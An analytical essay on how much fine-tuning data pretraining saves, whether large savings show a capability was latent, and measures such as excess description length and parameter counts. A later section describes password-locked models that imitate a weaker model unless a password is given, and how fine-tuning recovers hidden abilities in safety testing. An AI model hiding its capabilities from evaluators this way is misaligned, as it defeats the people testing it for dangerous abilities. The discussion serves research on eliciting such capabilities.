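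The remaining explanation is that the fine-tuning recipe doesn't suit the model or the amount of data. The effect of augmentation on COCO shows that the recipe can determine whether pretraining helps or hurts. When He and colleagues reduced COCO to 35,000 images, even the pretrained detector overfit under their usual settings until they searched for new ones. In language models, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the sudden switch from pretraining to instruction tuning with a gradual one. Overtraining then did less damage, and the models still performed well on the target. Mixing in some pretraining data throughout also helped, consistent with Kotha and Liang's finding that such replay reduces forgetting. If the damage depends on how training moves between the same two objectives, the pretrained weights cannot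 be its only cause.

Rofin and colleagues found that starting from a sharper checkpoint had the same effect as a higher learning rate, because each update disturbs the existing features more. A learning rate that suits one checkpoint may therefore be too high for a later one. Lowering the rate reduces forgetting but can leave the model less well adapted to the target, so tuning cannot always remove the harm.

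### Extrapolating to large fine-tuning sets

The 2021 formula cannot give a negative D_T, and changing k, α or β does not fix this. The fitting method has the same restriction. A negative D_T would make the share of effective data from transfer negative, and the logit axis that Hernandez and colleagues used cannot show a negative share.

In the experiment, a network of 1 million parameters pretrained on text had a multiplier below 1 on the datasets above 100 million characters, which means pretraining did harm. The formula does not predict this. It gives a multiplier of 2.0 at 100 million characters, 1.15 at a billion and 1.02 at 10 billion, which implies that pretraining becomes unnecessary with a large dataset but carries no risk.

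A formula for D_E, which is always positive, can allow for harm. Suppose the from-scratch error falls as D^−s and the fine-tuned error falls more slowly, as D^−t, so that the two lines cross at D_× on logarithmic axes. The multiplier is then

D_E / D_F = (D_× / D_F)^(1 − t/s),

which is above 1 before the crossing and below 1 after it.

*Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) studies a network that predicts the energies of materials and the forces on their atoms. The network was pretrained on quantum-mechanical calculations that take less compute, then fine-tuned on more accurate ones. With 1,000 accurate data points, pretraining helped more than a tenfold increase in data would have. When the error trends with and without pretraining are extrapolated, they cross at about 720,000 points for energy and 317,000 for force, beyond which pretraining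 would increase the error. If pretraining multiplies the effective amount of energy data by exactly 10 at 1,000 points, and the multiplier follows a power law, it falls to about 2 at 100,000 points and 0.45 at 7.2 million.

The last figure shows the opposite danger, that this formula predicts harm whether or not it occurs. The formula uses two straight lines with different slopes, which must eventually cross. Real curves may instead merge, as they did for the detectors of He and colleagues and for the differential-equation networks. Savings measured on small datasets cannot show whether the curves will merge or cross.

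The 2021 formula can also be far too pessimistic. For Code Llama, it predicted about a fiftieth of the observed saving, even though the fine-tuning set contained hundreds of billions of tokens. Pretraining can therefore still help when the fine-tuning set is large, but a saving on a small set does not rule out harm on a larger one. Before relying on an extrapolated saving, a team would need at least one well-tuned from-scratch run near the intended dataset size. If the full model is too expensive to train for this test, smaller models can show whether the multiplier is approaching 1 or has already fallen below it, although pretraining may help at one model size and harm at another.

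## Does a large data saving show that the capability was already there?

One possible explanation for a large data saving is that the model already had the ability after pretraining, and fine-tuning only brought it out. For example, a pretrained model that needs only 300,000 characters of Python to match a model trained from scratch on 142 million may already have been able to program. A latent capability is an ability that a model has but doesn't show without prompting or fine-tuning. Latent capabilities matter in safety testing because a tester who tries only a few prompts may miss a dangerous ability that someone else could bring out with a little training.

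In *2025 alignment predictions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wanted such tests to include fine-tuning for this reason. Someone replied by asking whether there is any test a model would still fail after fine-tuning on enough data. They gave the example of virology, where they expected a billion tokens of relevant papers to make a large difference.

If a model counts as capable of whatever fine-tuning can make it do, almost any network is capable of almost anything. Even a randomly initialised network would count as capable of writing Python, because it could learn to do so with enough training. Fine-tuning and training from scratch use the same algorithm and differ only in their starting parameter values, so the algorithm gives no basis for counting one and excluding the other. Under this definition, a model that needs ten examples is as "capable" as one that needs ten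 billion.

Fine-tuning produces a different network from the pretrained one, so the fine-tuned network's success is only indirect evidence about the original, but that evidence can be strong. If a model answers chemistry questions correctly after ten examples that show where to put the answer, it did not learn chemistry from those ten examples. A natural criterion is that fine-tuning reveals a capability only when it takes far less data than teaching the capability from scratch.

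### Earlier versions of the criterion

OpenAI's paper on Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gives a similar definition in an appendix. It lists conditions that are each enough for a model to count as capable of a task. One is that people can get the model to do the task by prompting it, changing its internals directly, or fine-tuning it on much less data than it saw in pretraining. Another is that the model can do a second task that requires doing the first.

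The Codex team wanted to distinguish models that cannot write correct code from models that can but don't. They gave the models prompts containing three solved problems, with either correct or subtly faulty solutions. The models wrote worse code after the faulty solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The results with correct solutions are direct evidence that the models could do better. The team also needed to show that the models could tell when a user wants correct code. They assumed, without testing it, that fine-tuning could easily teach a model to recognise an instruction to write correct code.

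The limit in this definition is loose because it compares fine-tuning data with pretraining data. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so a billion tokens of virology papers would be only a two-thousandth as much. Under the definition, fine-tuning on those papers could count as "revealing" knowledge of virology that it had in fact taught. Easy tasks raise the same problem. If a randomly initialized network can learn a task from 1,000 examples, a pretrained network probably can too, whatever its pretraining data contained. The definition also requires that the technique "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities", but that is the distinction it was supposed to explain.

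Beth Barnes restated the definition in a 2021 post on LessWrong, *call for research on evaluating alignment funding advice*. One commenter argues that fine-tuning reveals what a model already knew if the fine-tuning is minimal, but admits having no precise definition of "minimal". Another objects to the condition about a second task, arguing that nobody can know from the outside that a model has to do one task in order to do another, because it may have found a different way to do the second.

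D_T compares fine-tuning data with from-scratch data, which removes at least the problem with easy tasks. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) used a similar comparison to test what pretraining had taught. They gave language models eight reasoning tasks, first without fine-tuning and then after fine-tuning on about 60 to 4,000 examples. They assumed that a model with useful representations would need only a few examples to adapt to the wording of the task. They compared the models' learning curves with those of a baseline that had pretrained word vectors but no other pretraining.

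They also added a control that D_T lacks. In one version of each task they removed nearly all the language, so that a sentence comparing the ages of two people became two numbers with a gap between them, and the possible answers became nonsense words. If a model learns this version just as quickly, its knowledge of language does not explain its success. These are the accuracies in percent for comparing ages, where guessing gives 50:

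| Model | No fine-tuning | Average over the curve | Best | Average drop without language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 98 | 98 | 100 | 51 |
| BERT, whole-word masking | 70 | 82 | 100 | 15 |
| BERT-Large | 50 | 52 | 57 | 0 |
| Baseline | 49 | 58 | 79 | 0 |

The averages give more weight to small fine-tuning sets. RoBERTa-Large could already do the task and relied on the sentence to do it. The second model also learned much faster than the baseline, so its pretraining saved fine-tuning data, but it lost far less accuracy than RoBERTa-Large when the language was removed. Talmor and colleagues conclude that it learned part of the task during fine-tuning. Learning curves alone would not have shown this difference between the two models.

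Even RoBERTa-Large's ability was narrower than the task's name suggests, since it compared ages almost perfectly between 15 and 105 but failed outside that range. The comparison with the baseline also doesn't measure D_T, because the baseline was a different, much simpler network and fine-tuning changed only the output layers of the pretrained models.

### From a saving to a capability

Written out in steps, the argument from savings is:

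1. Trained from scratch, a network needs D_E of target data to reach a certain loss.
2. After pretraining, it reaches the same loss with D_F, which is far smaller.
3. Pretraining supplied the difference.
4. Therefore the pretrained model already had the capability.

D_E and D_F are uncertain measurements. D_E also depends on how well someone trains a separate network, so better regularisation of that network can halve the saving without changing the pretrained model. What the pretrained model can do presumably doesn't depend on the weight decay used for the other network, so the saving isn't a direct measure of the pretrained model's capability.

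Even perfect measurements would not show that the capability was already there. D_T is defined as the number of characters of Python that pretraining replaced, so a large D_T shows only that pretraining supplied something useful, not necessarily what those characters would have taught the network. Several things other than the ability to write Python could produce the same saving.

The saving may come partly from general features. A network trained on ordinary text learns to repeat a name that appeared earlier, close brackets and quotation marks, and continue a list in the same style. These skills help it predict Python, and a network trained from scratch has to learn them from Python data. The saving includes the data needed to learn them, though none is specific to programming.

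Shared vocabulary could also contribute, because a pretrained network already has useful vectors for the English words in function names and comments. An experimenter could measure this contribution by keeping the pretrained embeddings and resetting every other parameter to random values. Talmor and colleagues used a roughly similar baseline, and its word vectors helped little on the age task without training.

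Pretraining may also make the network easier to train, as it did for the object detectors that He and colleagues trained. Easier training can look like a saving in data, but it is weak evidence that the network already had the capability.

Hernandez and colleagues speculate that pretraining supplies part of an ability. They imagine the target data as lying on a surface that training examples gradually cover. Pretraining covers some of the surface, but more thinly than the same amount of target data would. If this is right, D_T measures how much coverage pretraining provided, and since coverage increases gradually, there's no particular D_T at which the network gains the ability.

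*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) has a definition that fits this weaker conclusion better. Under it, a capability in the pretrained model is relevant to a new task if fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used lets the model use that capability to answer correctly. The pretrained capability is then part of the new ability but need not be all of it.

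The paper also distinguishes strongly relevant capabilities, which pick out a feature that determines the answer, from weakly relevant ones, which may pick out an accidental feature. Suppose a set of photographs shows cows on grass and camels on sand. A network that already recognises grass and sand will need very few examples to learn to separate the animals. Its D_T will be large if the test photographs have the same backgrounds, but the network will fail on a cow on a beach.

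### Five cases

The Python figures in this table come from the 2021 formula. The others are invented to show where a large or small saving would mislead.

| Task | D_E | D_F | Multiplier | Ability before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Python with 40 million parameters | 142 million characters | 300,000 | 475 | Poor, and still poor afterwards |
| Telling whether a number is above 50 | 200 examples | 50 | 4 | Complete |
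| Predicting random digits | 5,000 digits | 50 | 100 | Nothing to be good at |
| A task with very varied cases | 100 million examples | 1 million | 100 | Doubtful |
| Predicting English text in a new cipher | 1 billion characters | 10,000 | 100,000 | Cannot know the cipher |

In the Python case, the multiplier is in the hundreds, but performance is still poor. With Kaplan's constants for web text, the fine-tuned network would have a loss of about 3.79 nats, while a network of that size would reach 2.96 with unlimited data. Those losses are equivalent to choosing evenly among about 44 tokens and 19 tokens, respectively. These constants don't give real losses for Python, but the Codex results suggest a similar conclusion. The Codex model with 42 million parameters trained on 159 GB of Python, roughly a thousand times the D_E in the table, and solved only 5% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short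 programming problems, with one attempt at each. The fine-tuned network had almost no Python to begin with, so even a saving of 475 times leaves it with the equivalent of far too little.

Conversely, a small D_T on an easy task is not evidence that the capability was missing. In the number task, a pretrained model may already be able to identify the numbers above 50 and need its 50 examples only to learn that the answers are "A" and "B". A from-scratch network needs only 200 examples, so pretraining can't save more than that.

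In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett uses random digits as an example of data with little to learn. They are also easy to model, because the best possible prediction gives every digit a probability of one in ten, for a loss of 2.30 nats. A multiplier of 100 would mean only that the pretrained network needed a hundredth of the data to learn that the text consisted entirely of digits. Once both networks reach that minimum loss, D_E is not well defined.

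In the varied task, pretraining saves 99% of the data, but fine-tuning still needs a million examples, which is enough to teach a network a great deal. Another task might need 1,000 examples from scratch and 10 after pretraining. The multiplier is again 100, but ten examples could hardly have taught the task, so it is much more plausible that the model already had the ability. The two cases differ in the absolute size of D_F.

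The cipher case shows that pretraining can save a huge amount of data even when the model certainly lacked the knowledge it needed. Suppose someone replaces each letter of the alphabet with another according to a random key chosen after pretraining. For a randomly initialized network that reads one letter at a time, enciphered English is exactly as hard to learn as ordinary English, because the network has learned nothing about either. It might need a billion characters. A network pretrained on ordinary English only has to learn which letter stands for which, so a few pages might be enough. The multiplier is enormous, even though the network could not have known which of about 4 × 10^26 possible keys would be chosen.

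The pretrained network could already predict English once it had the key, but that is a different capability from predicting enciphered text, which is what the loss measured. Similarly, a large saving on Python might reflect a good knowledge of English and structured text, together with some facts about Python that came only from fine-tuning.

### The added-Python control

The argument is also weaker if the pretraining data included the target task, because pretraining would then have taught the task directly. Hernandez and colleagues checked for this using models without fine-tuning. Adding 0.3% Python to the pretraining text raised the models' effective data from 0.3% of the text to 1.35%, a 4.5-fold increase. Counting each character of Python hidden in the text once therefore can't explain the result.

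To see what the control leaves open, suppose that a share H of the text was hidden Python, that each character of Python had the effect of a characters, and that real transfer from text contributed T. All three amounts except a are percentages of the text:

T + aH = 0.3 before the addition,

T + a(H + 0.3) = 1.35 after it.

Subtracting one from the other gives a = 3.5, so T = 0.3 − 3.5H. With no hidden Python, the whole effect was transfer. With 0.043% hidden Python, or about 10 million characters, half the effect was transfer, and with 0.086%, or about 21 million characters, none of it was. Hernandez and colleagues' conclusion that most of the effect was transfer therefore holds only if hidden Python made up less than about one character in 2,300.

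This calculation assumes that every character of Python has the same effect, which may be wrong. If the first few million characters taught the network more than later ones, even less hidden Python could explain the result. Adding different amounts of Python would show whether the effect is proportional. Finding and removing any code in the text would be a more direct test.

The factor of 3.5 suggests that text helps. If training on text had given the network nothing useful for Python, the added characters should have counted about once each. So even if hidden Python explains all of the original effect, the text seems to have made that Python more valuable. The experiment can't show whether this came from knowledge of English words in comments, general prediction ability or something closer to programming. It also used models without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the saving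 at 300,000 characters came from hidden Python.

### Average loss and performance on a task

D_T also depends on the loss used to measure it, which for Python was averaged over all tokens, including those in comments. Suppose a fifth of the tokens are in English comments, and pretraining lowers the loss on those by 2 nats without improving the predictions of code. The average loss then falls by 0.4 nats. If the from-scratch curve falls by 0.6 nats for each tenfold increase in data, pretraining appears to multiply the Python data by 4.6.

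Better prediction of comments is unlikely to explain a multiplier in the hundreds. On the same curve, a multiplier of 475 requires the average loss to fall by 1.6 nats. If the whole improvement came from comments, the loss on them would have to fall by 8 nats. But the example shows that D_T can be well above zero even when the model is no better at the part of the task that matters.

Machine translation provides evidence that task performance can improve while loss gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) measured both after pretraining on different mixtures of languages. It scored translations with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference. From English to German, BLEU rose as loss fell, whatever the pretraining data. From English to French, BLEU sometimes rose while loss rose. If two models differ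 in this way, the one with more effective data as measured by loss has less as measured by BLEU.

Loss followed a smooth scaling law in every case, even where BLEU did not, so a smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee that the model is improving at the task. For French, the irregular BLEU scores seemed to come from pretraining data poorly matched to the task, and the irregularity disappeared when the pretraining text was entirely French. The paper concludes that loss alone is not enough to judge how well pretraining data suits a translation task.

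BLEU is an imperfect measure too, and this may explain some of the disagreement. The Codex team found that BLEU scores for correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably, and that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. They preferred to run each program and check its output.

*Amuro and Char* (2024), a study of how pretraining affects fine-tuning, found another mismatch. On some tasks, models improved early in pretraining and then levelled off. On others they never improved, even with different numbers of examples in the prompt. The tasks that never improved included MNLI and XSUM, two datasets that were relatively likely to have leaked into the pretraining text, while the tasks that did improve were not in that text. So neither leaked data nor a lower loss always raises a score.

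Loss is still informative. Within the Codex family, where the training data and test were the same for every model, the fitted loss falls from about 1.05 nats at 42 million parameters to 0.50 at 12 billion, and the share of HumanEval problems solved in one attempt rises from 5% to 29%. It is harder to say what level of success counts as having the ability. With 100 attempts per problem, the largest model found a correct answer to 72%. Its parameters and loss are the same whether it gets one attempt or 100, so we can't use any value of D_T to decide whether it "can" solve a problem it gets right once in 50 tries.

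Experimenters could calculate D_E from task scores instead of loss, as Howard and Ruder did with classification errors. D_E would then measure the data saved in learning the ability in question, but the curves would be harder to work with, because a task score can stay at zero over a wide range of data and then rise quickly.

### What a large saving is good for

Data savings still have advantages over a yes-or-no judgement about capability, because they come in degrees, as abilities usually do, and put different models and tasks on a common scale. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that effective data might show smoother trends than accuracy, and so provide a better way to compare architectures and training methods.

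Data savings are also cheap to measure when target data is scarce and a pretrained model already exists. A laboratory that can afford to pretrain a model can usually afford to compare fine-tuning it with training from scratch, although careful tuning would multiply the cost.

Success with a very small D_F is also good evidence that much of an ability was already there, though there is no exact cutoff. Suppose 90% of models with an ability show it after fine-tuning on 50 examples, and 5% of models without it do too. Success then multiplies the odds that the ability was already there by 18, which raises a probability of 50% to about 95%. With a million examples, far more of the models without the ability would succeed, so success would be much weaker evidence.

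This suggests that the from-scratch network is better used as a control. If it also succeeds with 50 examples, the pretrained model's success is not evidence of prior ability. If it fails, pretraining made a difference. But a from-scratch network is a weak control because it lacks everything that pretraining provides, as the cipher case shows. A stronger control would be a network pretrained on the same text with all material about the task removed, which for Python means removing the code. If this network needs just as little fine-tuning data, the original model's advantage came from general knowledge. If it needs much more, the original model had learned something specific from the removed material.

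Testing on cases that the fine-tuning examples did not cover also helps. Talmor and colleagues fine-tuned models to compare ages between 43 and 120, then tested them on ages between 15 and 38. A model can't succeed on this test by memorising the training examples, but it might succeed by using a rule it learned during fine-tuning. The smaller the fine-tuning set, the less likely it is that the model learned the rule then.

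Whether a fine-tuning dataset is small enough to show that the capability was already there depends on how much a network could have learned from it, and the number of examples is a crude measure of that. One long example can contain more information than a hundred short ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) therefore counts bits, while *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts how many parameters fine-tuning has to change. Researchers can also hide a known ability in a model and measure how much fine-tuning is needed to restore it.

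A small D_F is stronger evidence that a capability was present than a large D_F is that it was absent. Even if the model has the capability, fine-tuning may fail because of a poor learning rate or confusing examples. A commenter on Barnes's post also suggests that a model might use some knowledge to make plans while the parts that produce its answers cannot access it. Fine-tuning the answers might then take a lot of data, or fail, even though the knowledge already affected what the model did.

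## Measuring what fine-tuning adds in bits and in parameters

Counting bits or parameters shows more directly than counting examples how much fine-tuning added to a network. Researchers can partly check both counts using models whose abilities they have deliberately hidden.

### Excess description length

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues count bits using prequential coding, which compresses a sequence by predicting each item from the items before it. A hypothetical sender has a set of questions and their answers, while a receiver has only the questions. Both have identical copies of a model and have agreed on every detail of how to train it.

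1. The sender encodes the first answer using the model's predictions. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is the model's loss on that answer in bits.
2. The receiver decodes the answer with the same predictions.
3. Both train their copies on that question and answer in the same way, so the copies stay identical.
4. They repeat these steps for each remaining answer, using the updated model each time.

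At the end, the receiver has the same trained model as the sender, although the sender never sent any parameters. The message length is the sum of the losses on the answers, each measured just before the model trained on that answer. Both sides can then make more passes over the same data without sending anything else.

Part of this cost pays for details of individual answers that even the trained model can't predict. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts that part:

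EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on answer i before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. The result estimates how much information from the training set the model absorbed and can use on new examples.

The next table compares two invented models on the same five questions, each with four possible answers. Model A has to learn the task, while model B can already do it but hasn't been told which task to do.

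| Example | A: probability of the right answer | A: bits | B: probability of the right answer | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 5.57 | | 2.87 |

Suppose that after several more passes, model A has a test loss of 0.25 bits and model B has a test loss of 0.15 bits. The EDL of model A is then 5.57 − 5 × 0.25 = 4.32 bits, and that of model B is 2.87 − 5 × 0.15 = 2.12 bits. Model B ends with the lower test loss but absorbed about half as much information, nearly all of it from the first example.

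EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and data. Networks usually train on batches, and EDL counts every example in a batch at its loss before the update. If model A had trained on all five questions as a single batch, each would have contributed 2 bits. With the same final test loss, its EDL would have been 10 − 1.25 = 8.75 bits, twice the earlier figure. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as meaningful, since some algorithms extract information more efficiently than others, but they recommend keeping the algorithm fixed in any comparison. The order of the examples also affects a single measurement, so averaging over several random orders gives a more reliable figure.

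### Toy models of learning

Random answers are the simplest test, because learning them doesn't help with new questions. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 2 bits on every training and test answer, so its EDL is zero however many examples there are. If it then memorises the training answers, the first-pass losses stay the same, but overconfident guesses on new questions raise the test loss. With 100 examples, the first-pass losses total 200 bits, so a final test loss of 3 bits per answer would give an EDL of 200 − 300 = −100 bits. Expected EDL can be negative only if some update is expected to increase the loss on new data, as memorising does here.

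A network can therefore store a lot of information while its EDL stays at zero. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters, the small matrices that LoRA adds to a network, to memorise sequences of random tokens. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. None of that would count towards EDL, because one random sequence doesn't help to predict another.

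In a second toy model, one example is enough to identify the correct rule. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, each of which predicts a different answer to the first question. The loss on that answer is 3 bits. After training on it, the model assigns all its probability to the correct rule, so its test loss falls to zero and EDL is 3 bits. If the rules also predict different answers to every later question, those 3 bits of information lower the loss by 3 bits per question, or 3,000 bits over a thousand questions. A very small amount of information can therefore greatly improve a model that has already learned all the rules.

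Donoway and colleagues go further and state that a yes-or-no answer can carry much more than one bit about which rule is right, which is true of a single surprising answer but not of the average. If only one of the eight rules predicts "yes", a "yes" has a probability of 1/8 and carries 3 bits, but a "no" carries only 0.19 bits, and the average is 0.54. The average can't exceed one bit because an answer can't, on average, carry more information about the rules than it contains, and a yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit on average.

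New abilities often consist of many separate pieces, as vocabulary does. In the third toy model there are K equally common concepts, and the model learns each one from a single example, which lowers its loss on that concept by Δ bits. The expected EDL after n examples is approximately

EDL = KΔ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts worth 5 bits each, this gives:

| Examples | Share of concepts seen | EDL | EDL per example |
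|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2.3 bits | 0.23 |
| 100 | 63% | 132 bits | 1.32 |
| 179 | 83% | 267 bits | 1.49 |
| 500 | 99% | 480 bits | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 500 bits | 0.50 |

EDL per example rises and then falls. Each early example teaches one concept, which rarely comes up in the test, while later examples mostly repeat concepts the model has already learned. The paper describes EDL as accelerating until the model has seen nearly every concept, at about K ln K examples, or 460 here. But by the paper's formula, total EDL grows fastest at K examples and EDL per example peaks at about 1.79K, both much earlier.

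The test distribution also affects EDL. A rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of test questions lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits, so learning it adds little to EDL. In safety testing, the dangerous questions may be a small part of a broad test, so a low EDL on the whole test could hide a large change on those questions.

The last toy model separates the format of an answer from its content. If every answer must begin with "The answer is", a model learns those words from a few examples, and its loss drops quickly before it has learned anything about the subject. EDL per example can then fall while the model learns the format, rise while it learns the content, and fall again at the end. The T5 model that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned may have gone through the first two stages, since its loss fell sharply at first and then hardly moved. Scoring only the part of the output that contains the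 answer, or teaching the format beforehand, avoids this problem.

### Eliciting and teaching in language models

*Bits That Count*, an empirical companion presented at ICML 2026, applies EDL to real models. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a billion-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

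EDL per token fell steadily as the fine-tuning set grew when the model already had the ability, but rose at first when the model had to learn it, as in the toy model with many concepts. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, often only a few bits from one example. With randomly shuffled labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, which suggests that the other values came from real structure in the data.

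In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers taught a model a skill such as multiplication, written with an operator, before measuring EDL on the target task. This prior training changed the pattern from teaching to eliciting and reduced the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100. Comparing two pretrained models could not have shown this as clearly, because they differ in many ways besides their knowledge of multiplication.

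*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar relationship for individual facts. The strongest predictor of how quickly the model learned a fact during fine-tuning was latent knowledge, meaning whether the pretrained model already contained the fact but didn't reliably produce it in its most likely answer. The facts were pairs of terms and identifiers from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical vocabulary.

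Both results show that prior knowledge makes learning faster, but not that fast learning always comes from prior knowledge of the task. Under the toy formula, a new task with only two concepts has its peak at about four examples. An experimenter who starts with ten examples would see only the decline after the peak and could mistake easy teaching for eliciting.

Large batches can cause the opposite mistake. When the whole fine-tuning set fits into one batch, EDL per example equals the loss before fine-tuning minus the final test loss. That difference grows whenever more data lowers the test loss, so EDL per example rises even if the model already had the ability. The shape of the curve is therefore informative only when the batch is much smaller than the smallest dataset.

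### How few parameters are enough

Limiting the number of trainable parameters caps how much information fine-tuning can add to a network. If fine-tuning can change only 100 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, it can add at most 3,200 bits, even with a million training examples. A network that becomes good at mathematics after such a small change must already have contained most of the information required.

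*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured how much fine-tuning improves a model when only some randomly chosen parameters are trained and the rest stay fixed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Choosing the parameters at random is useful because picking the best ones for a task would itself add information about the task.

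Performance rose with the number of trained parameters along a logistic curve. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of that number, and training 100 parameters recovers 50% of the gap while training 10,000 recovers 95%, then training 10 would recover 19% and training 1,000 would recover 81%. Such a curve has no sharp boundary between eliciting and teaching.

Recovering the first half of the gap may consist largely of learning the answer format, in which case training 100 parameters has revealed much less than half of the ability. The gap is also measured relative to full fine-tuning, so recovering 95% of it means little on a task where even the fully fine-tuned model performs badly.

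The argument from limited storage weakens as the number of parameters grows. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapter to a pretrained network and to a randomly initialised one. It stored 2.80 bits per parameter on the pretrained network and 0.71 on the random one. The second figure was low because the random network's outputs were too small for it to make confident predictions. After the researchers added one trainable number to scale the outputs, the adapter stored 2.96 bits per parameter on the pretrained network and 3.23 on the random one. An adapter can therefore store about as much on a random network as on a pretrained one. They also cite work in which LoRA on frozen random networks recovered most of the task accuracy of full training, so a good result from a small adapter doesn't establish that the pretrained network already had the ability.

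Donoway and colleagues report that LoRA starts to do worse than full fine-tuning when EDL exceeds a threshold number of bits per trainable parameter, which was above 1 for teaching but only about 0.01 to 0.1 for eliciting. The teaching threshold is close to the measured storage capacity of an adapter. The eliciting threshold is 20 to 340 times below that capacity, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain it. More probably, selecting an existing ability takes little information but still requires enough parameters to steer the network accurately. For example, if an ability has an EDL of 1,000 bits and steering takes 20,000 parameters, the threshold is 0.05 bits per parameter, even though the adapter is using very little of its capacity.

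Another approach measures how far a description of the change can be compressed. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of performance, given access to a particular model. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt pretrained models to mathematics, translation and instruction following. Reaching strong performance from a model that had only been pretrained often took megabytes or gigabytes, but post-training reduced this to less than a kilobyte. Like D_T, this measure can include a baseline, in this case the length of the shortest program that doesn't use the model.

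Nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program, so any measured length is an upper limit, and it can depend heavily on the compression method. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained LoRA adapters and then compressed them as far as possible while keeping 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. For mathematics on Qwen2.5-7B, this took 0.41 bits per parameter of the original adapter. The adapter has about 40 million parameters, so the total is roughly 2 megabytes, hundreds of times more than a program of a few kilobytes.

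In the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, needed 1.03 bits per number to preserve its improvement, more than twice as many as the general model. More prior knowledge therefore does not always mean fewer bits, possibly because the two models had different things left to learn. The compressed size describes the change that fine-tuning made, so a model with more knowledge can still need a complicated change to improve further.

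### Models with abilities hidden on purpose

A naturally hidden ability is hard to use as a test because nobody knows for certain that it exists. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by hiding abilities deliberately. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned these locked models on good answers without the password and measured how much of the original performance returned.

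On tasks with long answers, such as writing code and solving mathematics problems, one example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, it took a few hundred. A test for hidden abilities that allowed only 50 examples would therefore have missed the ability on MMLU.

Much of the difference probably comes from how much information each example contains. In a talk about *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, one of the researchers pointed out that a multiple-choice example provides basically one token of information, and that eight examples restored most of the performance in mathematics. If each of those eight solutions has 200 tokens that average half a bit, together they contain 800 bits. Three hundred answers to four-option questions contain 600 bits if the model starts by guessing evenly. By this rough estimate, the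 two sets contain similar amounts of information, although the multiple-choice set has nearly forty times as many examples.

Fine-tuning didn't always restore the full ability. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, performance never reached the level it had with the password, probably because the model couldn't imitate the example explanations well. When the example answers came from a weaker model, performance stayed below the password level on many tasks, however many examples there were. So if fine-tuning fails to restore an ability, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

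The amount of data needed to recover an ability also depended on how it was hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks to apply sequences of simple functions. Some networks learned all the functions and were then fine-tuned to hide half of them, while others were trained with the password rule from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to recover to the same extent. The total was still small, which suggests that the results for the larger models didn't depend entirely on the abilities being hidden superficially.

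*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) introduced models whose hidden abilities were harder to bring out. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning brought out those abilities. The paper recommends fine-tuning as the method of choice for capability tests where it is possible.

These experiments may make hidden abilities look easier to restore than they usually are. Before or during locking, the models trained directly on strong answers to the test tasks, and those answers may be easier to bring back than an ability picked up incidentally during pretraining. The experiments also show only how often a small fine-tuning set succeeds when a model has the ability, not how often it would succeed when the model lacks it. To find out, researchers could train matching models on data that never includes the hidden functions, then fine-tune both groups on the same examples. If both groups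 learned equally fast, a small D_F would not distinguish between them.

### Where EDL and D_T disagree

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) introduced surplus description length, the direct ancestor of EDL, in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. They plotted loss against the number of training examples and chose a target loss in advance. The number of examples at which the curve reaches the target is the same kind of measurement as D_E. Surplus description length is the area between the curve and the target, so it also reflects how bad the predictions were before the curve reached the target.

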